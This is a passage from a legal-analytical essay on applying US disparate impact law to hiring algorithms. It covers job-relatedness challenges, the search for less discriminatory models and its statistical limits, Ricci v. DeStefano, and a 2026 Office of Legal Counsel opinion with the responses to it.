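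The model that sorted applicants by postcode shows why this is a problem. Its predictions, 12 months for northerners and 18 for southerners, have a standard deviation of 3 months. If actual stays have a standard deviation of 10 months, the correlation between predicted and actual stays is 0.30, which is respectable for a hiring test. Yet the predictions reflect only how likely each applicant is to belong to group A or group B.

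Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" such models unless someone can show that the correlations are spurious. Pauline Kim argues in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that courts can and should require more than a correlation. Courts could question what the model is trained to predict, demand a reason for the correlation, or check whether the model is valid within each group. These challenges work against different kinds of model.

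### Challenging the target

The developer chooses the target, so a plaintiff can ask why. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) would require the defendant to justify its definition of good performance as part of its defense. *Albemarle* supports this requirement because the Court rejected a correlation between test scores and supervisors' rankings that nobody could interpret.

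The classic example is the hospital algorithm that scored patients by their predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for extra help. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions.

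The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a criterion study that used cost as the measure of success, even one that reported results separately by race. The researchers also trained new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

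After the study came out, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was not discriminatory. No court ruled on whether cost was a justifiable target. The hospital could have defended that choice because such programs are partly meant to save money by preventing emergencies, so a judge would first have had to decide what the program was for.

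Courts may be reluctant to judge business necessity. Kim notes that they tend to defer to employers about which skills a job requires. She argues that an employer deserves less deference if a computer found the criteria and the employer never considered them. Her argument is good for a model's inputs but weaker for its target, because someone at the company or its vendor must have chosen the target.

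### Asking for a reason

Challenging the target does not help against the postcode model, because an employer has an obvious interest in how long people stay, and the data may record it perfectly. The objection is that the model predicts who will stay by using postcode as a proxy for group membership.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, is an essay in the form of a court opinion about a fictional police department staffed by animals. The department uses a model to predict how well applicants will perform, and the model strongly favors carnivores over herbivores. In the sample data, two carnivores have actual performance scores of 100 and 200, and two herbivores have 50 and 150. The model gives both carnivores 150 and both herbivores 100. Its predictions have a correlation of about 0.45 with actual performance, but it cannot distinguish stronger from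 weaker performers within either group. The court holds that the department must explain why the model predicts performance, not just show that it does.

Grimmelmann and Westreich justify this by analogy with disparate treatment. An employer may not reject herbivores outright, even if they perform worse on average, so it should not be able to do the same indirectly by inferring diet from home addresses. This seems right, but it is a bigger change than it looks, because the Guidelines accept a purely statistical study and Grimmelmann and Westreich openly reject them on that point.

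*Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes the more conventional requirement that an employer analyze the job, identify its important functions and build the model around them. This would exclude commuting distance or a favorite song unless someone could connect them to the work. The requirement fits the statute's words "for the position in question", and employers already know how to do job analysis. But they would lose some accurate predictions that nobody had thought of, which are a large part of what they pay for in a machine-learning model.

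An employer also needs a reason for its cutoff. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a 51% chance of success and everyone in another group 49%. An employer that hires only people above 50% would exclude the entire second group over a difference of two percentage points. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of business necessity, which excuses only the difference in the underlying outcome, from a strong form, which also excuses the extra disparity that a cutoff creates. *Lanning* is closer to the weak form because the court required SEPTA to justify its 12-minute limit, not just the value of fitness.

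### Testing each group separately

The EEOC guidelines that the Court applied in *Albemarle* called for separate results for minority and nonminority employees wherever feasible. The postcode model would fail such a test. Within each group, postcode makes no difference to how long employees stay, so the correlation of 0.30 falls to zero.

Small samples are the usual obstacle to validating a test. With 40 employees in a group, a measured correlation of 0.30 between test scores and job performance is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.56. Albemarle's study included only four Black employees because of the company's own past discrimination. The Court did not treat that as a permanent excuse, and quoted the guidelines' rule that an employer must validate the test for minority workers once it becomes feasible.

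### A correlation of 0.30 with biased ratings

Separate testing can fail even with plenty of data if the measure of performance is biased. The employer might prove that scores from the hiring model that selected 30% of group A and 20% of group B have a correlation of 0.30 with supervisors' ratings. If the ratings were accurate, hiring the top 26% of applicants by score would raise average performance by more than a third of a standard deviation.

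But a rating is actual performance plus the supervisor's error, so the relationship the employer has measured has two parts:

Cov(score, rating) = Cov(score, performance) + Cov(score, error)

Cov, the covariance, measures how far two things vary together. If the errors are random, the second part is zero and the correlation understates how good the model is. Employers' experts often adjust for this, for example by raising a correlation of 0.30 to 0.42 if half the variation in ratings is random noise. The adjustment is wrong if the errors depend on group membership and the model has learned to predict them.

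Suppose both groups perform equally well, but supervisors rate members of group B a fifth of a standard deviation too low. The model picks up a little under half of this penalty through proxies. If scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to produce the whole gap between 30% and 20%. A weak predictor gives most people similar predictions, so a small penalty moves many of them below the cutoff.

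The bias barely affects the correlation, which in this example is 0.30 with the biased ratings and about 0.29 with actual performance. It is also about 0.29 within each group, so calculating it separately for each group would not reveal the bias. The model correctly predicts that group B's ratings are lower. The employer has shown that its model can rank people within a group, but it has not shown any reason to place group B lower, which is the plaintiff's complaint.

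The guidelines quoted in *Albemarle* said that employers should examine supervisors' ratings closely for bias, and noted that new minority employees might get low ratings because they had less chance to learn the job. An employer could compare the ratings with something harder to distort, such as error rates or completed work, or check whether the gap in ratings persists when supervisors don't know whose work they are rating. If no such evidence exists, the employer should probably lose, because it has the burden of proof.

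### Models that no one can explain

Burrows warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The law is unsettled on whether an employer can defend such a system. The statute does not mention explanations, and the Guidelines accept criterion studies that don't provide them.

Kim would not allow a statistical relationship alone to justify an uninterpretable model with a disparate impact. In her view, people can debate whether an employer should rely on a known factor, but they can't have that debate about an unexplained model. She cites a study that found employees who installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Installing a browser might be a sign of initiative, or the correlation might be a coincidence. According to Grimmelmann and Westreich, bank regulators took a similar position in 1997. They would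 accept a variable in a credit-scoring model without further scrutiny if it was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

Selmi (2022) thinks existing disparate impact law is adequate for algorithms, including black-box ones, and that algorithms will probably discriminate less than people do. Managers' reasoning is opaque too, which supports this view.

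A company defending a disparity could also invent a plausible explanation for almost any variable. Grimmelmann and Westreich suggest, for example, that a taste for up-tempo songs might predict good policing because the music motivates officers to exercise. They rightly want empirical evidence for such explanations. Even a true explanation may not help the employer, since the postcode model is harder to defend because everyone can understand how it works.

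At least under the Guidelines, a company can probably justify a model it can't explain, but only if it can explain the target, meaning what the model is trained to predict. The company would need to show that the target reflects the job, that the measure of performance is not itself biased, and that the predictions hold for new applicants within each group. Many employers would have to get this evidence from a vendor, which may call it a trade secret. Grimmelmann and Westreich would let the vendor keep its secret but bar the employer from relying on the model's accuracy in its defense.

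## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer that proves business necessity can still lose at the third step of a Title VII claim if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. For example, an employer may have good evidence for the hiring model that selected 30% of group A and 20% of group B, but it can't lawfully keep that model if it has refused another that does the same job with a smaller gap between the groups.

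### Who has to prove an alternative

The third step began as a remark in *Albemarle*. The Supreme Court said that after an employer shows that a test is job-related, the plaintiff may still show that other tests "without a similarly undesirable racial effect" would also serve the employer's legitimate interest. Albemarle had already lost at the second step, so the Court did not need to elaborate.

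The burden of proof varies by statute:

| Law | Who has to prove that an alternative exists or doesn't |
|---|---|
| Title VII | The plaintiff, though some appeals courts have also made employers rule out alternatives as part of business necessity |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Nobody; an employer that relied on a reasonable factor wins even if it had a better option |
| Fair Housing Act | The plaintiff, under the regulation that HUD now proposes to remove |
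| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The plaintiff, if the court accepts disparate impact claims at all |
| EU directives and the UK Equality Act | The defendant, as part of showing that the practice is proportionate |

The law under Title VII is less settled than the statute's text suggests. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces a line of cases back to *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), in which a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial effect. *Albemarle* cited *Robinson* without disapproval, and some courts took a similar approach even after 1991. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company barred its delivery drivers from wearing beards. The rule fell hardest on Black men, who more often have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible.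 The court expected the company to prove that it had no effective alternative, and the company failed because it could easily have exempted men with the condition.

Courts want evidence that a plaintiff's alternative would reduce the disparity, so a hypothetical one isn't enough. When the Boston police officers' challenge to the hair test for drugs returned to the appeals court in 2016, they argued that the city could have given follow-up urine tests to the few officers who failed. The court thought a factfinder could reasonably conclude that this would be as accurate and would harm fewer Black officers, so it let the claim continue.

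### How much performance an employer must give up

For algorithms, the definition of an alternative has two parts. Let *U*(*h*) be the performance of a model *h*, such as its accuracy, and let *D*(*h*) be the gap in selection rates between two groups. If a company uses the model *h*₀, another model *h*′ is a less discriminatory alternative when:

*U*(*h*′) ≥ *U*(*h*₀) − ε  and  *D*(*h*′) < *D*(*h*₀)

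The tolerance ε is the largest loss of performance at which the two models still count as equivalent. Black and colleagues would set it case by case, at the point where the organization using the models could treat them as interchangeable. They also want the reduction in disparity to be meaningful, since shrinking a gap from 10 points to 9.9 helps almost nobody.

A statistician can measure how much performance a company would lose by switching models, but can't say how much loss the law requires it to accept. Suppose the original hiring model's scores have a correlation of 0.30 with job performance and an alternative's have a correlation of 0.28. If the employer hires the top 26% of applicants, the switch lowers the average performance of its new employees by about one-fortieth of a standard deviation. A court would probably reject the alternative if it required an "equally effective" model,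 but would probably accept it if it required only a "comparably effective" one.

American courts have used both phrases. Justice O'Connor wrote in *Watson* that cost and other burdens matter in deciding whether an alternative would be "equally as effective", but only three other justices joined that part of her opinion. A majority adopted her wording in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before that decision. Black and colleagues conclude that Title VII requires only comparable effectiveness. This is the better reading, but it is far from certain because the Supreme Court had not settled the question before *Wards Cove*.

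Legal authorities also disagree about how much cost matters. *Lorillard* said that avoiding the expense of changing a practice does not justify an otherwise unlawful one. In 1971 the EEOC said that the expense an employer should reasonably bear rises in proportion to the size of the impact. Other courts have rejected alternatives that were expensive and might not have reduced the disparity. In housing, HUD required in 2020 that an alternative be equally effective without "materially greater costs", then in 2023 restored a rule without that requirement. Regulators have sometimes expected companies to give up revenue. When the CFPB acted against the car-loan businesses of Honda and Toyota in 2015 and 2016, it identified three alternatives to letting dealers mark up interest rates, all of which would have reduced income from the loans.

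### Model multiplicity

Prediction problems usually have more than one best model, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black and colleagues give the example of classifying ten people when the lowest achievable error rate is 10%. The best model gets one person wrong, but that could be any of the ten, so ten different models are equally accurate. With thousands of people, there are vastly more ways to distribute the errors, and some of the resulting models select the groups at more similar rates. Without this multiplicity, the third step would be of little use against algorithms, because any change that narrowed the gap would also make the predictions worse.

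Black and colleagues infer that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one "almost always exists", though they don't promise that the improvement will be large. The more accurate a model is, the fewer errors there are to redistribute. Most hiring models are far from perfect, so they leave a lot of room for a less discriminatory alternative. That partly offsets the advantage employers have at the second step, where even a weak correlation may be enough to justify a model.

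Some practical evidence supports multiplicity. Black and colleagues cite researchers who found alternatives to a criminal risk tool that were within 1% of its accuracy and had racial disparities more than 10% lower. They also describe Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model after civil rights groups complained about its use of borrowers' education. The monitor found a disparate impact on Black borrowers and identified several models that reduced it while performing comparably.

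Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They trained about four million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Among models built from the same data with the same method, the racial gap in selection rates often varied by about 20%, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. But each model learned from a sample of at most 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a million records would probably see less variation.

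### How a search runs

A developer begins by choosing a performance measure and setting aside some data for testing. It then produces many candidate models, usually in three ways:

- It changes the features. The developer of the postcode model could drop postcodes, or replace them with something closer to the reason people leave their jobs.
- It retrains the model with a different random seed or a different sample of the data, which can change who gets selected even though the method is the same.
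- It varies the objective by adding a penalty for the gap between groups.

With a penalty, the training formula becomes:

minimize over *f*:  (1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ ) + λ · *D*(*f*)

When λ is zero, training minimizes only prediction error. Raising λ puts more weight on reducing the gap, even if error increases. This method requires data on group membership during training, and lawyers disagree about whether using the data that way is lawful. A developer who instead changes features or seeds needs the data only to test the finished models.

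The developer then plots every model as a point, with disparity on the horizontal axis and prediction error on the vertical axis. The alternatives are the points to the left of the original model and no more than ε above it. The lower-left edge of the cloud of points is the Pareto frontier, where the developer can't reduce either disparity or error without increasing the other.

A search like this could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for stopping, based on the expected benefit of training one more model:

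expected gain = P(next model beats the best so far) × average improvement if it does

The developer stops when it can be confident that the expected gain from another model is worth less than the cost of that model. Hays and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that the next model beats the best so far, and the limit holds whenever the developer chooses to stop. After 61 models, for instance, a developer can say with 95% confidence that this probability is at most 11%. If the best model has a gap of 3.75 points, one more attempt would then reduce the gap by less than half a point on average. After about 1,000 models, the average reduction falls to less than a twentieth of a point.

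In their experiments, the actual gains shrank faster than these limits suggest. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and the computing cost about $0.00004 per model. A company could show a court this kind of calculation as evidence that it had searched enough. But the calculation covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, and the company has to decide how much a smaller disparity is worth to it. A court could check that decision by working out the implied value from the point at which the company stopped searching.

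### An alternative to the hiring model

Suppose a search produces a model that predicts job performance as well as the original and selects the same number of people, 520.

| Model | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 10 points | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| Alternative | 330 of 1,200 (27.5%) | 190 of 800 (23.75%) | 3.75 points | 0.86 | 1.9 |

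With the alternative, thirty more members of group B and thirty fewer members of group A get through. On these applicants, the employer could have avoided more than 60% of the gap without losing any measured performance. That is strong evidence for the plaintiff, even though some gap remains. The alternative only has to be less discriminatory than the original, but it also satisfies the four-fifths rule, and its remaining gap falls below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

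With this many applicants, the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about zero to 7.6 points, so the z of 1.9 doesn't show that the remaining gap is due to chance.

The alternative's results also need checking on new data, because the developer chose it for doing well on the old data. If a developer trained 100 models whose true gaps were all 10 points and tested each on a separate batch of 2,000 applicants, luck alone would make the best one appear to have a gap of about 5 points. Testing them all on the same applicants shrinks this effect, because much of the sampling error is then common to all the models, but doesn't eliminate it. The remedy is to test the chosen model once on applicants not used in the search.

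The alternative model's ability to predict performance needs the same check, which is harder because the model selects some people the employer rejected and never saw at work. Whoever tests the alternative should also calculate selection rates for other groups, because a model that narrows a racial gap can widen the gap between men and women.

### Statistical, mathematical and computational limits

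*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines whether courts can define a less discriminatory alternative precisely and whether companies can find one. The paper takes the training data and the prediction target as given, although a plaintiff could challenge either.

The search for a less discriminatory alternative faces a statistical problem. In a lawsuit, both sides may already have seen all the data, leaving none for a fair test of a proposed alternative. A plaintiff could then propose a rule that selects exactly the people who succeeded in the company's old records, along with every applicant in its new ones. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. A court would recognize the flaw in a rule this crude. However, a flexible model can memorize its data to a lesser degree,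 which is harder to recognize because there is no sharp line between memorizing and learning.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by its projected performance. The court must reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original on future cases and to have a significantly smaller disparity. If the two models are of the same type, their results on representative data are a fair guide to future performance. If a plaintiff offers a huge neural network to replace a simple formula, the court should be more suspicious, because complex models are more likely to memorize their training data. A court could avoid some of this difficulty by having a neutral expert hold back part of the employer's data before the plaintiff starts searching.

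The mathematical question is whether a company can truthfully say that its disparity was unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues measure performance as the share of good candidates a model selects (the true-positive rate) minus *c* times the share of poor candidates it selects (the false-positive rate). The constant *c* reflects how costly a bad choice is. They prove that an equally good alternative with no disparity exists exactly when the original's performance is no higher than:

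*U*\* = 1 − min[ *n*₁/*n*₊ , *c*·*n*₂/*n*₋ ] × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of each group that would succeed (*b*₁ is the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers who would succeed and fail.

In the hiring example, suppose that 30% of group A and 20% of group B would do the job well, which makes 520 good candidates and 1,480 poor ones. A perfect model would select exactly those 520 and have a gap of 10 points. The best way to remove the gap is to select 80 poor candidates from group B as well, which raises the false-positive rate by 80/1,480, or 5.4 points. If *c* is 1, *U*\* is about 0.95. An ordinary model that selects 250 good candidates and 270 poor ones scores about 0.30 (48% minus 18%), far below the limit.

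The formula lets the employer select extra people. If the employer has only 520 places, it has to replace 48 good candidates from group A with 48 poor ones from group B, and the limit falls to about 0.88. Either way, the employer can't argue that the disparity was mathematically unavoidable. But this isn't enough for the plaintiff to win, because the proof allows decisions that would require knowing each candidate's future performance. Laufer and colleagues accept that there may be no usable model that comes close.

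Laufer and colleagues show that finding out whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every large case efficiently. They also give an efficient method for getting as close to the least discriminatory model as a company likes, provided it has full information about the population. If the law ignores trivial improvements, then, NP-hardness doesn't excuse a company from searching.

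They also tested simple searches on two public datasets. For each search, they drew up to 100 retrained models, chose the one with the smallest gap between men and women on one part of the data, and measured that model's gap on another part. On the Adult dataset, which has about 32,500 census records, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average model's by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. Performance improved slightly for random forests and fell slightly for logistic regression. On the German Credit dataset, which has only 1,000 records and began with a very small gap, no search reduced the gap significantly.

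Even the successful searches often missed the best model. With random forests on the Adult data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues sensibly warn against punishing companies for this, as *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* had suggested.

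### What a plaintiff can show with small models

Plaintiffs have the burden of proof under Title VII but rarely have the data, computers or expertise to build a rival to a commercial model. The first research gap that Chien and colleagues list is how to find an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a plaintiff could prove that a better model exists without building it.

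Their method estimates how far the defendant's model is from the Pareto frontier. If *f*\* is the defendant's model, the plaintiff tries to show that a developer with the same resources could train a model *f* such that:

Loss(*f*) ≤ Loss(*f*\*)  and  *D*(*f*) < *D*(*f*\*) − δ

Loss is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, and δ is the reduction in disparity that the defendant passed up. A large δ suggests that the defendant could have found a better model with little effort.

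The method borrows from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers add parameters and training data. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for how the whole frontier moves as the model and training set grow. The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties for disparity, plots them and fits the formula's seven constants to the results. In principle, seven small models are enough. The plaintiff then enters the sizes of the defendant's model and training set to estimate the frontier for models of that size. This requires those two numbers, some test data and a small sample of the training data, but no access to the model.

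The derivation depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other information in the data, so there are no proxies, and that belonging to one group shifts everyone's chance of success in the same way. It also assumes that the best models fit the patterns in their training data equally well, however large the disparity in that data.

In their experiments, Cen and colleagues relaxed the assumption about proxies. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each and used two features to determine each record's group. They then trained models of several sizes, with 100 penalty settings and three runs of each. The predicted curves followed the measured frontiers closely but not perfectly, and several different sets of constants fitted about equally well.

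The method is promising, but it does not yet provide strong evidence for a courtroom. The experiments used no real data and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. They also used about 300 models for each size, not seven. Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because a plaintiff's small models will probably fall short of the true frontier. But the wrong constants could still make the defendant's model look worse than it is, and the method gives no margin of error.

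A court might also decide that an employer can't refuse to adopt a model that nobody has built. Cen and colleagues expect this objection and suggest using the estimate to support a request for the defendant's data or model, which may be its best use for now. The plaintiffs in *Mobley*, for example, had trouble getting evidence, and an estimate showing that better models probably exist would give a judge a reason to order more disclosure.

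### Whether companies have a duty to search

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, also by Black and colleagues, argues that the company should do most of this work. To prove business necessity, a defendant should have to show that it reasonably searched for alternatives before using its model. The company would test for disparities before and after deployment, try changes to the development process, adopt any suitable alternative, and record why it stopped searching. The effort required would depend on the cost, industry practice and the severity of the disparity.

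There is a strong practical case for making developers search for less discriminatory models. They already train and compare many models to improve accuracy, so they would only need to measure each model's disparate impact as well. A rejected applicant would have to start without any of those models. A duty to search would also make companies disclose more, because they couldn't rely on a search in their defense while keeping its records privileged.

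The legal case for a duty to search is weaker. No court had ruled on such a duty when Black and colleagues wrote, and Title VII expressly requires the complaining party to demonstrate the alternative. When HUD made the same choice in 2013, it reasoned that neither side should have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues reply that a company would have to prove only that it searched, not that no alternative exists. Their best federal support is the Uniform Guidelines, which direct employers to investigate suitable alternatives as part of a validity study, but the EEOC plans to withdraw them. State regulators may matter more. Laufer and colleagues cite statements telling companies to search, including ones from New Jersey's attorney general and New York's financial regulator.

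Critics in the lending industry worry about the cost of the search. One financial services blog complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays and colleagues have largely answered this concern for small models, which cost almost nothing to retrain. Their answer doesn't extend to large language models, which an employer can't retrain if it rents them from a developer. Such an employer could still vary its instructions, its cutoff and the information it gives the model, but its vendor would have to do the rest of the search.

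The risk of overfitting means alternatives need proper testing, but it doesn't justify failing to look for them. The company's original model carries the same risk, because a developer also picked it from many candidates for doing well on old data.

Hindsight is a more serious objection. Suppose two models look identical before deployment, the employer picks one at random, and a year of real applicants shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court can judge the employer's past conduct fairly only on the data the employer had at the time, but should use all the data to decide what the employer does next. The word "refuses" in Title VII allows for this distinction. A plaintiff could present the better model once the new data exist, and the employer would become liable at the third step only if it then declined to switch. This is fair to the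 employer, but people rejected by the old model may receive no compensation.

A duty to search could also encourage companies to search only where they expect to change little. The developer of the hospital algorithm, for example, could have retrained it a thousand times to predict cost and stopped with a statistical guarantee that further retraining was pointless. Predicting illness instead brought a much larger improvement. A court reviewing a company's search should therefore ask whether the company ever reconsidered what its model should predict, as well as how many models it trained.

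## The constitutional objection and the limits on correcting a system

Disparate impact law gives an employer a reason to check how its hiring model affects each group and to change the model if the results are lopsided. But changing a practice because of its racial results is acting on race, which can be disparate treatment. Suppose the groups in the hiring example are racial, and the employer switches to the less discriminatory alternative, so that thirty fewer members of group A get through. An applicant who lost a place could sue, arguing that the employer switched to change the racial mix.

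A court could resolve that conflict within Title VII by deciding which of its two prohibitions takes priority. The constitutional objection goes further. The Constitution almost never allows the government to treat people differently by race, and on this view Congress can't avoid that limit by passing a statute that pushes employers to do it instead.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid consultants $100,000 to develop them. The consultants deliberately surveyed extra minority firefighters when they studied the two jobs, and two-thirds of the people who graded the oral exams were minorities. White candidates still passed at much higher rates:

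| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city charter required New Haven to fill each vacancy with one of the three highest scorers, so no Black candidate could fill any of the 15 vacancies. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, told the civil service board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and paid a neighbor to read the books onto tape. The city's lawyer advised the board that a statistical disparity was enough to justify a race-conscious remedy. New Haven threw out the results, and Ricci, other white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

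The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the city in 2009. Justice Kennedy reasoned that New Haven had rejected the results because the high scorers were white, which is disparate treatment unless something excuses it. Fear of a lawsuit does not excuse it, and an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The Court borrowed this standard from constitutional cases about government programs to remedy past discrimination.

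New Haven had plenty of evidence of a disparity, but it would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative. The consultants' work showed that the exams were job-related, and the Court rejected all three alternatives the city suggested. Nobody had shown that weighting the written and oral exams differently would be equally valid. Reading the charter more loosely to let more candidates compete would have amounted to adjusting test results by race, which Title VII prohibits. The evidence conflicted on whether the city could have used simulated job tasks instead.

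Justice Ginsburg's dissent would have let the city discard the exams if it had good cause to doubt that they were a business necessity. The majority's standard is harder to meet, because an employer must nearly prove the case against itself before it acts. The majority also suggested that if Black firefighters later sued over the exams, the city could defend itself with strong evidence that discarding them would have made it liable for intentional discrimination. In 2011, a federal appeals court still let one of those firefighters, Michael Briscoe, bring such a claim.

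*Ricci* interpreted only Title VII, so it left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the Court had merely postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide. He argued that the disparate impact provisions put "a racial thumb on the scales", because they often require employers to evaluate racial outcomes and act on them. He suggested that the law might survive as "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but he doubted that the statute fit this description, because it has no defense for employers that acted in good faith. No other justice joined his opinion.

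### The Office of Legal Counsel opinion of June 9, 2026

The Justice Department adopted Scalia's suggestion in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The chair of the EEOC had asked the office, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. The office concluded that they were not, because the agency's guidelines allow for liability based on effects alone and pressure employers into race-based decisions.

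Some headlines reported that the office had declared disparate impact liability itself unconstitutional. It actually kept the statute but read it very narrowly. In its view, disparate impact liability covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It derived three limits from this:

- Business necessity requires only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related.
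- A plaintiff must allege facts showing that a specific practice caused the disparity when the lawsuit begins, and must prove it later.
- A plaintiff must also prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

The presumption of job-relatedness would have covered both of Duke Power's requirements. The office argues that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company while leaving in place the finding that it had not intended to discriminate.

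The office relies heavily on three recent decisions. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The office cites it for the principle that the government may use race only for very limited purposes, such as remedying specific past discrimination. A statistical gap at an employer does not prove such discrimination. The office also uses the Court's criticism of broad categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" to attack the EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action, which the agency rescinded on June 30.

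The model for reinterpreting Title VII is the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Congress amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 to prohibit voting practices with discriminatory results. A federal judge ruled that a Louisiana congressional map with one majority-Black district probably violated the Act, so the state drew a second. Other voters challenged the new map. The Court held, six to three, that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander and that the Act had never required it. Justice Alito wrote that the Act imposes liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The Court said it was updating its old test for such claims, and the Office of Legal Counsel proposes to update *Griggs* in the same way.

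The last of the three, *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), came a week before the office's opinion. In this unsigned emergency order, a majority of the Supreme Court let Alabama use a congressional map that a lower court had found intentionally discriminatory. The order described *Callais* as resolving a tension between voting rights claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The office quotes that sentence but replaces the references to voting, in brackets, with disparate impact and Title VII. It also borrows the rule that a plaintiff's alternative map must serve the state's legitimate goals "just as well" as the state's own, and applies it to employment practices.

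Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses hire based on performance (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026), although *Griggs* already allowed them to do so.

### The replies

On July 1, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. The former officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, so its text was never only about motive. They also object that the office relies on Scalia's solo opinion, ignores how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two parts of the statute, and offers no evidence that disparate impact law pressures employers into race-based decisions.

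The office's reading fits the 1991 Act especially badly. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, but a presumption of job-relatedness moves that burden back to the worker. Under the statute, a plaintiff can win either because the employer fails to justify its practice or because it refuses a suitable alternative. The office effectively removes the first option by calling an equally effective alternative an essential prerequisite to "any imposition of liability". Its limits also apply to every claim under Title VII, although most of its constitutional authorities concern race and the Constitution restricts distinctions by sex less strictly.

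Critics also think *Callais* is the wrong precedent. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* calls the case "inapposite" because it concerned the Fifteenth Amendment's prohibition of racial discrimination in voting. The Court reasoned that Congress may enforce that amendment only against intentional discrimination, because Congress can't enforce a right by changing what that right is. The distinction is a good one for private employers, because Congress regulates them mainly through its power over interstate commerce, which has no such limit. It is weaker for state employers, where Title VII relies partly on Congress's power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment.

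But the distinction doesn't answer Scalia's objection that the government is pressuring employers to discriminate, and the wording of the *Milligan* order suggests that the majority's concerns go beyond the limits of the Fifteenth Amendment. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) oppose extending *Callais* but think the Court might do it. They describe the 1982 voting amendment as perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to pay attention to racial effects. If that amendment could not justify race-conscious action, they see no obvious reason why other disparate impact laws would. The office's opinion is therefore a weak reading of Title VII but a more plausible forecast of what this Supreme Court might do.

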